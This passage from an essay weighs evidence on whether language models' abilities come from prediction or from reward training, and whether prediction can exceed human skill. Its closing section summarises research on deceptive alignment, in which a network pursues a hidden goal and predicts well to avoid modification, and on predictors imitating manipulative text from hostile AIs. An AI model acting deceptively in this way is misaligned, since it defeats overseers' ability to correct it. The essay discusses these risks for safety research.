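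Failing every attempt is weak evidence as well. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Researchers who then see the model succeed after reinforcement learning may think it has a new ability, when it has only become much better at something it could already do. With enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. A pass@k result is therefore meaningful only if someone could realistically make that many attempts.

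A high pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. That is easy when a program can test the answers, and much harder for a legal argument or a business plan. A base model that produces one good plan in 50 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Reward training can therefore make an ability usable even if it only makes good answers more frequent.

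### Better answers without training

If the good answers are already in the base model, a better way of sampling might find them without any reward. To test this, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, made likely answers much more likely by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. Sharpening raises these probabilities to the fourth power. If only the choice of opening is sharpened, A has a weight of 0.4⁴ and B has a weight of 0.6⁴, so the model picks A 16 per cent of the time. If complete solutions are sharpened, A has a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and B has a weight of 2 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0162, so the model picks A 61 per cent of the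 time. Sharpening complete solutions therefore favours an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates the result. It has the model write 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps one of the two versions, favouring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It tries ten such rewrites before moving on to the next 192 tokens. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

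These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. Low temperature is a common setting that makes a model choose the most probable next token more often.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

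Their method achieved most of what reinforcement learning did in mathematics, without a checker or any change to the model. Sampling at low temperature alone produced about two-thirds of the reward-trained model's gain, so a large part of the base model's disadvantage came from choosing words too randomly. The programming result is less impressive than it looks, because the reward-trained model used for comparison had practised only mathematics. The same training lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21 to 13 per cent, so outscoring the trained version of that model is weak evidence for the method.

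The method also does much worse on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary sampling and 23 per cent for the reward-trained version. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8 per cent, hardly better than always choosing the most likely next token. More of its answers ended in repetition or never reached a conclusion. A base model's most likely solution is often right on moderately difficult problems, but on very hard ones the usual approach may be wrong.

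### A few decisions at the right moments

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find which tokens accounted for the improvement. They had the base model write a solution with its reward-trained version running alongside, and used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. This replaced only about 4 per cent of tokens but produced nine-tenths of the improvement.

They also tried to get the same effect with simple rules. The trained model began nearly every solution with "Alright" and often wrote "Wait" before checking something, so they forced the base model to use those words. The figures are the percentages of the 120 AIME problems that were solved.

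| Method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at about 4 per cent of tokens | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

A single opening word accounted for about a third of the improvement, probably because it led the base model to produce a more careful kind of text. That fits the simulator account, in which a prompt determines which character a base model plays. Forcing the model to write "Wait" made it perform worse because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. The trained model had learned when a pause was useful. Most of its other changes were to ordinary words, which no simple rule would have picked.

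This result can support either side. The base model wrote 96 per cent of the text and could continue competently from each word the trained model supplied. But the trained model had to make the important decisions, and each one changed everything that followed. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, about 6 percentage points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

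Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reached a similar result by looking inside the networks. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they looked for a pattern of internal activity that, when added to the base model, would make it write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the solution, while a classifier taken from the reasoning model controlled when each pattern was added.

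Venhoff and colleagues did this for nine pairs of models. In mathematics, adding the patterns closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 11 per cent when it was trained by distillation. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation can give it new ones. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

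The method relies on the trained model to decide when to use each technique, so its reasoning doesn't come from the base model alone. Deciding when to doubt a result is a large part of being good at mathematics, and a student who knew every technique but not which to use would fail most exams. These experiments show that prediction supplies the techniques, at least in mathematics, but reward training seems to have supplied much of the judgment about when to use them.

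### Training on tasks with many steps

The evidence so far comes mostly from problems that a model answers in one go after fairly short training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do, and suggested that practice over many steps in an environment might do so. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can do this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for practising problems in a planned order.

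Zhai and colleagues tested the second possibility with a search tool. Some of their questions need two searches in a fixed order, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant, on the same 200 practice problems, one by imitating expert searches and the other by reward. The table gives the number of problems out of 100 that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching.

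| Type of problem | Starting model | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the problems with dependent searches, the reward-trained model's lead over the starting model grew as both got more attempts, whereas such leads had shrunk in the earlier mathematics experiments. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training expands what a model can do on tasks of this kind.

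But the numbers are small. The reward-trained model solved five problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The difference between reward and imitation is more convincing, at nine problems to one. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mainly made the model favour search strategies it already used, and use the results better. Training therefore seems to have drawn out an existing ability more than it created a new one. The unchanged mathematics score is weak evidence in the dispute, because the training included no mathematics.

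Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a clearer advantage. They trained agents on programming, tool use, database queries and a simple game of crossing a frozen lake without falling in. The trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew, provided each attempt allowed enough turns. With few turns, their lead shrank or disappeared, and on some tasks the original model did better.

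To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action only 47 per cent of the time in programming and 43 per cent in the lake game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, those figures rose to 67 and 66 per cent. After such a mistake, the trained version finished 39 per cent of the programming tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the original. In the lake game, it finished 51 per cent, compared with 39 per cent.

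The training had therefore made the model better at recovering from mistakes, but no better at each individual step. LeCun assumed that language models would lack this skill when he argued that their errors compound, and models can rarely learn it from recordings of experts. Practice may have its clearest advantage over prediction in teaching recovery, though a predictor could also learn this skill from records that include plenty of mistakes and repairs.

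### When likely steps make an unlikely whole

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to act as the trained one did. The original model gave fairly ordinary probabilities to the trained model's individual actions. But for the full record of a task the trained model completed successfully, including its reasoning, the trained model's probability was around e^228, or 10^99, times the original model's. For the original model's own successful records, the factor was around e^26.

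The original model's chance of success was not necessarily 10^99 times lower, because the same solution can be worded in countless ways. But these factors do weaken one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that base models give the reasoning of trained models a low perplexity, and concluded that base models could already write such reasoning. Perplexity is an average per token, so a long text can have a low perplexity even if the model would almost never write it. They also measured this perplexity on only two problems.

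Suppose a task takes 20 correct decisions in a row, and a base model gets each one right half the time. After reinforcement learning, the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. The trained model then completes the task in about 36 per cent of attempts. The base model completes it in about one in a million, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is about 0.02 per cent. Measured by pass@256, the trained model has gained a new ability, even though training only made it more consistent at decisions the base model already got right half the time.

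Both descriptions are correct. On short problems, researchers can test whether the solution was already in the base model by sampling a few hundred answers. On long tasks, the base model may know how to do every part and still have no realistic chance of completing the whole. If a checker could mark each decision as it was made, the base model in this example could try each one up to ten times and would finish the task 98 per cent of the time. But such checkers are rare outside games and programming tests, and Zhu and colleagues name the lack of reliable feedback on single steps as a major difficulty in training agents.

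### Abilities that prompts don't bring out

Pachocki writes of unlocking the capability of pretrained models, which puts him closer to those who think reward training draws out abilities that models already have. In the same essay, he dates the discovery to mid-2023, when an OpenAI project called RLSlow gave its first convincing results. He had earlier described reasoning models to *Nature* in a similar way. The Decoder reported him as saying that pretraining builds a "world model" and that a second stage follows.

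Pachocki has seen far more of this training than outside researchers have, but his essay gives no measurements that would settle the dispute. The word "unlocking" also doesn't imply the limit that Yue and colleagues proposed. Pachocki writes that reasoning models are starting to carry out research projects and push the boundaries of science. Nobody had gotten a base model to do that by asking it many times. If base models already had those abilities, prompts and repeated attempts were a poor way to find them.

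Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about what such failures mean. One thought base models probably hadn't learned to act as agents. Asking a model to think step by step had improved its reasoning almost at once, but nobody had found a prompt that did the same for agency. The other replied that prompts hadn't produced very long reasoning either. Reinforcement learning produced it first, and afterwards about a thousand examples were enough to bring it out in another model, so an ability could be present in a base model for years before anyone found a way to use it.

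The second participant's point makes the drawing-out view more plausible but harder to test, because no result could count against the view if any ability that appears after training is assumed to have been hidden beforehand. The amount of training required is a rough guide to how much of the ability already existed. An ability that appears after a thousand examples was probably almost complete already, while one that takes millions of practice attempts may come much more from the practice.

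### How much computing power goes to reward training

DeepSeek's figures indicate what reward training cost in early 2025. Training R1-Zero by reward took 512 processors about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours. Renting the processors would have cost about $202,000. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 2.7 million hours on the same kind of processor, so reward training added around 4 per cent. The finished product, DeepSeek-R1, took another 46,000 processor-hours for training and preparing examples.

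That small addition of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 62 percentage points, which is easier to explain if most of the necessary knowledge was already in the model. But the gain could also be large because rewards train directly for success.

The 4 per cent figure is no guide to the leading models of late 2026, which have had much more reward training. DeepSeek had hardly used reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took too long to check, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. The companies that later built strong programming agents had to pay for those long attempts. If reward training took a larger share of a model's computation, the model would be harder to describe as a predictor with a small adjustment, though this wouldn't prove that reward training creates new abilities.

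### Short problems and work lasting hours

For short problems with a definite answer, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out ability the model gained from prediction. Given enough attempts, base models solve most of the problems that reward-trained models solve, and a few well-chosen words or internal changes produce much of the same improvement. Reward training is still important in practice, because without it a user might have to read 256 answers to find the right one. The evidence is less clear for the hardest problems, because lucky guesses matter more there and better sampling helps less.

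The evidence favours a larger contribution from practice on longer work. An agent has to notice its mistakes, recover from them and keep going, and a small improvement at each step can mean that it usually completes a task it used to fail almost every time. However, the experiments used small models, and their tasks needed only a handful of searches or actions, far less than the working week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published a comparison of a strong base model with its reward-trained version on work of that length. If the pattern continues, prediction would supply most of the knowledge and techniques such work needs, but a predictor without practice would still rarely finish it.

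## Whether predicting human data can lead beyond human ability

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Prediction may therefore supply much of the knowledge behind today's agents, but only knowledge that people already had. A model that continued human writing perfectly would write only as well as people do. If so, prediction levels off at human skill, and a system has to act and learn from the results to get the rest of the way to general capability, or to go beyond it.

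Whether a limit at human skill would prevent general capability depends on whose skill sets the limit. A predictor that levelled off at the skill of an average writer would fall short of general capability. If it instead matched the best humans in every field, it would be competent across most kinds of intellectual work, which no person is. That limit would still allow general capability, though it would rule out superhuman mathematics or medicine.

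The supply of human text is also limited, and Genewein and colleagues note that models are growing faster than the stock of new text they can usefully learn from. Models can write more text themselves, but there is some evidence that training each generation on the raw output of the last makes them worse. It may work better to let a model spend more computation on each answer, keep the improved answers and train the next model to predict those. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning from its own search. The next model is still trained by prediction, but the improvement comes from the extra computation and from whatever picks out the better answers.

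### Predicting a text and writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that training on prediction does not limit a model to human intelligence, because a text can be much harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to report what happened in the laboratory, but a model predicting that section has to work out the results before it sees them. The model also gets only one pass through its layers to predict each word, while an author may spend days revising a page.

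Human mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. A person makes an arithmetic slip without effort, but an observer who can predict the specific slip probably has to understand both the sum and the person. Yudkowsky compares this observer to an actress who could play the person convincingly, slips included, without being equally bad at arithmetic.

His list of products and their prime factors, which Habryka used against the simulator account, illustrates the same point, and so does a list of hashes. A hash function turns any input into a string of characters that looks random. It is quick to compute, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to work backwards except by trying one input after another. Suppose someone picks random six-digit codes, runs the function once on each, and publishes a web page that lists each hash followed by its code. A model that reads the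 page from left to right must predict each code from its hash.

If the model can't reverse the function, its best option is to give each of the million possible codes the same probability. Its loss on the code is then ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. A model that could reverse the function would have a loss close to zero. Log loss therefore rewards an ability that the author of the page doesn't have.

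### What a finite model learns

A model is very unlikely to learn this ability from such a page. Finding the code by trial takes half a million attempts on average, far more work than a network does before it writes the next token. A large model could memorise all million answers if it had seen them, but twelve-digit codes would have a trillion.

Gradient descent also relies on small improvements, and reversing a good hash function offers none. Such functions give unrelated outputs for similar inputs, so a partly correct method for reversing one predicts no better than guessing. As with any rarely needed skill, learning to reverse the function would also hardly lower the average loss.

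Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued over this gap. One critic accepted that prediction doesn't stop at the human level but thought the post's reasoning was invalid, because the lowest possible loss on a task is weak evidence of the loss a particular system will reach. Others replied that the post meant only that training keeps rewarding improvement past human ability. That is true, but as one of them pointed out, it is also true of nearly every task, including calculating the digits of pi. The post's point answers anyone who thinks the training objective sets a ceiling at human ability, but only experiments can show how far an affordable model will get.

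A model that understands a subject better than the people who wrote about it will still reproduce their errors when it predicts their text. To get better output, people have to change what they ask for, as with the target reward in Decision Transformer, or how they sample from the model.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that sampling can be enough for a model to outperform the people whose data it learned from. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The records gave the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained three models, each on games by players rated up to a different limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program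 Stockfish at three levels of strength.

The models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, but only when the software sampled moves at a very low temperature. At temperature τ, the software raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the model almost always picks its most likely move.

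This table shows the effect in two invented positions. In both, 40 per cent of players find the right move. In the first, the others make six different mistakes, each made by 10 per cent of all players. In the second, the others all make the same mistake. The figures are the percentage of the time a perfect predictor of these players would choose the right move.

| Temperature | Six different mistakes | One shared mistake |
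|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 |

Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. It removes mistakes that differ from person to person but makes shared mistakes more frequent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best expert it learned from, because its results are the average of all the experts' results.

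In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent. The change raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they make one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

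The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get beyond 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its data were too uniform, since they found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in this way. Players rated 1500 may not know what the strongest players know, so a vote among them can't supply that knowledge.

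Voting can also combine the knowledge of people who know different things. Suppose three experts each answer every question in their own field correctly and guess among four options in the other two fields. Each expert gets half of all questions right. Averaged over the three experts, the right answer to any question has a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 17 per cent, so a predictor trained on their answers and sampled at low temperature gets everything right. This matters more for general capability than the chess ratings do, because it shows how a model could be better than each of its sources across all subjects without being better than any specialist in their own.

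Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Guessing facts that nobody has written down

A model could also go beyond its data by guessing new facts correctly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theory of hallucination by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. That theory uses an old statistical rule that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If a training set contains 1,000 statements of fact and 200 of them appear only once, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next true statement will be one the model hasn't seen.

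A well-calibrated model therefore has to give roughly 20 per cent of its probability to statements that weren't in its data. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. On those assumptions, almost all of the 20 per cent goes to falsehoods, and no learning method could make discoveries. This mathematical form of the human-data ceiling follows from assuming that the data contain no clues about what else is true.

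Uzunoglu and colleagues dropped that assumption. In science, what people already know makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. Call these statements the frontier, and suppose that each of them has a chance of at most β of being true. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the expected share of its statements that are discoveries is then at most about

β × (share of facts seen exactly once)

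With β at 0.5 and the share at 20 per cent, that is at most one statement in ten. The model also makes errors at a fixed rate per discovery. It makes one false claim for each discovery if every statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, and nine if the chance is one in ten.

To test this, they trained two families of open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences that would have specified effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries, and this held across different sampling methods and amounts of reasoning.

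So training on what people know can produce correct answers that people don't yet have. These discoveries are modest, however, because a new formula combines elements that every chemist knows. The model also can't separate its discoveries from its mistakes, so someone has to test them in a laboratory.

### Whether new concepts need contact with the world

Genewein and colleagues describe a more serious limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. People took thousands of years to form concepts such as force by observing the world, putting what they saw into symbols and testing the result. Language models receive the finished concepts, and may be able to recombine them with great skill and speed without being able to form new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors, defends the strongest version of this view, that computation can't discover basic new concepts without someone who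 experiences the physical world and connects it with symbols.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it limited to what scientists knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

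That is probably right, but no person could have done it either. Getting from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity took more than two centuries, many scientists and many new measurements. Genewein and colleagues discuss the barrier as something that might stop a single AI at about the level of AGI, short of superintelligence. It is therefore a weaker objection to the claim that prediction can produce general capability than it first seems. They reject that claim on other grounds. They say that scaling up pretraining alone won't be enough for AGI, though they think the present approach might reach it with reward training, tools and other additions.

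Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, makes the case in more detail in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many observations, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks that AI has mastered induction and is close to mastering deduction, but that language models are structurally incapable of the kind of abduction that produces new scientific theories.

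His example is Einstein's discovery of general relativity. When Einstein began in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly every measurement. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known problem was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce prediction error on such data would have had almost none left to reduce, so its training would have favored adding Vulcan over rebuilding the theory of space and time.

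Einstein imagined an observer falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating box in space, who would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks this step depended on physical experience, which a language model lacks. He accepts that a modern model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly have derived the equations of general relativity and avoided the mathematical error that delayed him by two years.

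The argument about prediction error is the best part of this, but it applies to a model that predicts the positions of planets, whereas a language model predicts what physicists write. In 1907, some physicists were writing about the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could have spotted that conflict. People have also described what falling feels like. A text predictor would therefore have had more relevant information than his comparison suggests, though that doesn't show it would have made the jump. One historical case also can't establish that a whole class of systems is incapable of such jumps.

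### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

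Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest language model they know of that was trained on historical text. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computation. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. The model trained on historical text did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text explain part of the remaining gap.

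Levine and colleagues gave these models programming problems to test whether they could learn something new to them. Nobody in 1930 had written a program for a digital computer, so the prompt contained a few examples in the programming language Python, and each model got 100 attempts at every problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than those trained on the web, although they improved slowly as they grew. Every program they got right was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but inventing a theory would require far more.

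The model's prediction error on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off for later events.

It's hard to keep later knowledge out of these models. The filter for talkie's training data missed some documents with wrong dates or modern introductions, so the model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. In a test of scientific discovery, a single misdated textbook could make a model appear to discover something it had only read. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces a similar model, TypewriterLM, and tests it for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that the training data included modern text.

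GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, comes closest in aim to Hassabis's test. Its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes training a base model on text from before 1900, then on physics texts from the same period, then on example conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning for discovery. Because of that last stage, even a success wouldn't show that prediction alone was enough.

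All these models are too weak for their failures to be much evidence. talkie learned from less than 2 per cent as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There may never be enough old text to train a model that matches those of 2026.

### The mathematics of 2026

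Mathematics provides much stronger evidence about what AI can do beyond existing human knowledge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, all with the same sign error. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

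Other results from the same year concern some of the best-known questions in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that language models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another.

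No text written by people contained these proofs, so a system built from a language model can go beyond human knowledge even though it began by imitating people.

They don't show that prediction alone could have done it. OpenAI's strongest models all have extensive reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, and mathematics suits that training unusually well because a program can check a proof without knowing the answer in advance. This means a model can earn reward for a proof that no person has found and that is therefore missing from human text. But reward training only works if some attempts succeed, so the base models must have been able to produce many of the necessary steps. It is as hard to tell here as in the smaller experiments on reasoning whether the training drew out an existing ability or created a new one, though testing the base models on the same problems would help.

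The results also bear on Zahavy's January 2026 argument. Somebody has to invent a counterexample, and many proofs depend on a new construction that no rule supplies. This counts against a reply Zahavy could make, that most of the work is deduction because the problems and the axioms were already there. He says that mathematics also needs the jump, with abstract structures taking the place of physical experience. If he is right, systems built on language models now make at least some jumps. Solving set problems doesn't test the further step of choosing which questions to ask, or of replacing the axioms as Einstein did.

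### Data that people didn't write

The human-data ceiling applies only to data that people produce. Weather records measure the atmosphere, not forecasters' judgments, so a model that learns from them can become better than any forecaster. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, learned from 40 years of these records to give probabilities for the weather up to 15 days ahead. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found that it did better on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures than the leading conventional system, which runs many simulations of the physics of the atmosphere. GenCast's training did draw on human knowledge of physics, because scientists had used a physical model to fill the gaps in the records.

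Proteins are another case. In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) trained models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as language models fill in missing words. As the models improved, their internal activity held more information about how the protein folds, which no person can work out by reading the sequence. The researchers then had to train a further component on known structures to turn this information into three-dimensional shapes.

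Both examples show that training on prediction, with no reward for acting, can produce superhuman ability. But GenCast can only forecast weather, and the protein models work only with proteins. The data that make it possible to exceed human ability cover narrow subjects, while the broadest data come from people.

Video might provide data that is both broad and independent of human writing. People choose what to film, but not how water pours or a ball bounces. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and had it generate what came next. Without task-specific training, Veo 3 could pick out objects, detect edges, edit pictures and show how to use simple tools. It also solved small mazes by generating a video of something moving through them. Given ten attempts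 at each maze, it solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes at least once, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2.

Like GPT-3 in 2020, Veo 3 attempted many tasks that its developers had not trained it for, and did worse than specialised systems at most of them. The progress from Veo 2 to Veo 3 suggests that video prediction may keep extending to more tasks, but nothing in these tests exceeds what people can do, and a child could easily solve a maze of that size.

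Zahavy doubts that watching video is enough. In his view, Veo shows an unsupported apple falling because that is what usually follows in its training data, and it has no model of gravity. He is more hopeful about systems such as Genie, another Google DeepMind model, which generates a scene that responds to a user's actions. An AI could use a more accurate system of this kind to try out thought experiments, such as cutting the cable of Einstein's lift. Genie still learns by predicting video, so a predictor could provide part of the contact with the world that Zahavy considers necessary, but something else would have to choose which experiments to run.

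## Whether a very strong predictor would stay free of goals

A predictor that could go beyond human knowledge would be far more dangerous if it had goals of its own. Log loss doesn't reward steering, as janus argued, but a network might still acquire a goal that happens to go with good predictions. A model with no goals could also do harm by accurately predicting someone with harmful goals.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined both dangers. They first assumed that a language model had learned only to predict the world, and asked how people could use it safely. They then asked how likely training was to produce such a model.

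### Asking a predictor for useful work

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and hides the empty case behind a picture of the diamond, a perfect prediction of the camera's view still shows a diamond. A language model's "camera" is the process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data. The model needs to know a lot about the world to predict that data, but people can only ask it what the data would contain, and the data may be wrong.

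A prompt supplies part of a text, and the model continues it with what would probably come next. People who want useful work from the model therefore describe a text that would contain that work. In one test, a version of GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that no single solution exists, which is how most articles with that title would go. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that it would present a full solution, but what followed was vague.

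The team would give a stronger model a description of researchers starting a project and ask for the report they published a year later. To predict the report, the model would have to work out what the researchers did in between. Models of the time seemed to treat a future date as a sign of fiction. To address this, the team suggests labelling every training text with its real date and web address, so that people could ask for a page from a reliable site on a later date.

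### When the likeliest author is another AI

Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short article about the future of AI and then complete a sentence naming the author. It wrote "an AI writer". They find this worrying because the better the text people ask for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. A superb game of chess, for example, was almost certainly played by people in 1990 but by a computer in 2022. If the AI being predicted is hostile, its text may be written to manipulate the reader, and the predictor will imitate that text as well as it can. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals and isn't especially intelligent.

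Suppose a model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish a full solution to alignment within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would publish a fake one. If the prompt states that a solution has appeared, the hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it, so the chance that the solution is fake is about 91 per cent. Asking for too much can therefore produce a worse answer than making a modest request.

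People could make the model less likely to predict AI-written text by adding details to the prompt, such as a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories. This helps only up to a point, because the disaster is itself unlikely and a hostile AI that already existed could have faked the reports of it. Hubinger and colleagues also consider training only on older text, or asking only for things that people could produce themselves.

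The mathematics of 2026 makes the problem harder, because text from the end of that year gives a model good reason to predict that a proof of a famous open problem was written by an AI. Leaving out recent text would avoid this, but a strict cutoff can make a model much less capable, as it did for the models trained only on text from before 1931.

### Why prediction may be an easy goal to instil

A network trained to predict could contain an agent that has some other goal and predicts well only so that training doesn't modify it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is the approach most likely to avoid it, among those they consider potentially safe and competitive.

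Their reason is that the goal of prediction is simple to specify. Any network that predicts text well must hold detailed knowledge of the world, whatever its goal, so they compare only how much more it must store to specify that goal. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a lot of information, because the network needs some way to tell which states of the world people prefer. An agent that only wanted more paperclips could store that short goal and work out during training what its developers wanted to see. If training favours simpler networks, it might favour this deceptive agent. "Output what comes next in the data" is about as short as the paperclip goal, so the deceptive agent loses most of its advantage over a predictor.

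Pretraining also does little to reward a model for learning about its own situation, knowledge it would need to deceive anyone. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to learn this eventually, because it helps slightly with prediction.

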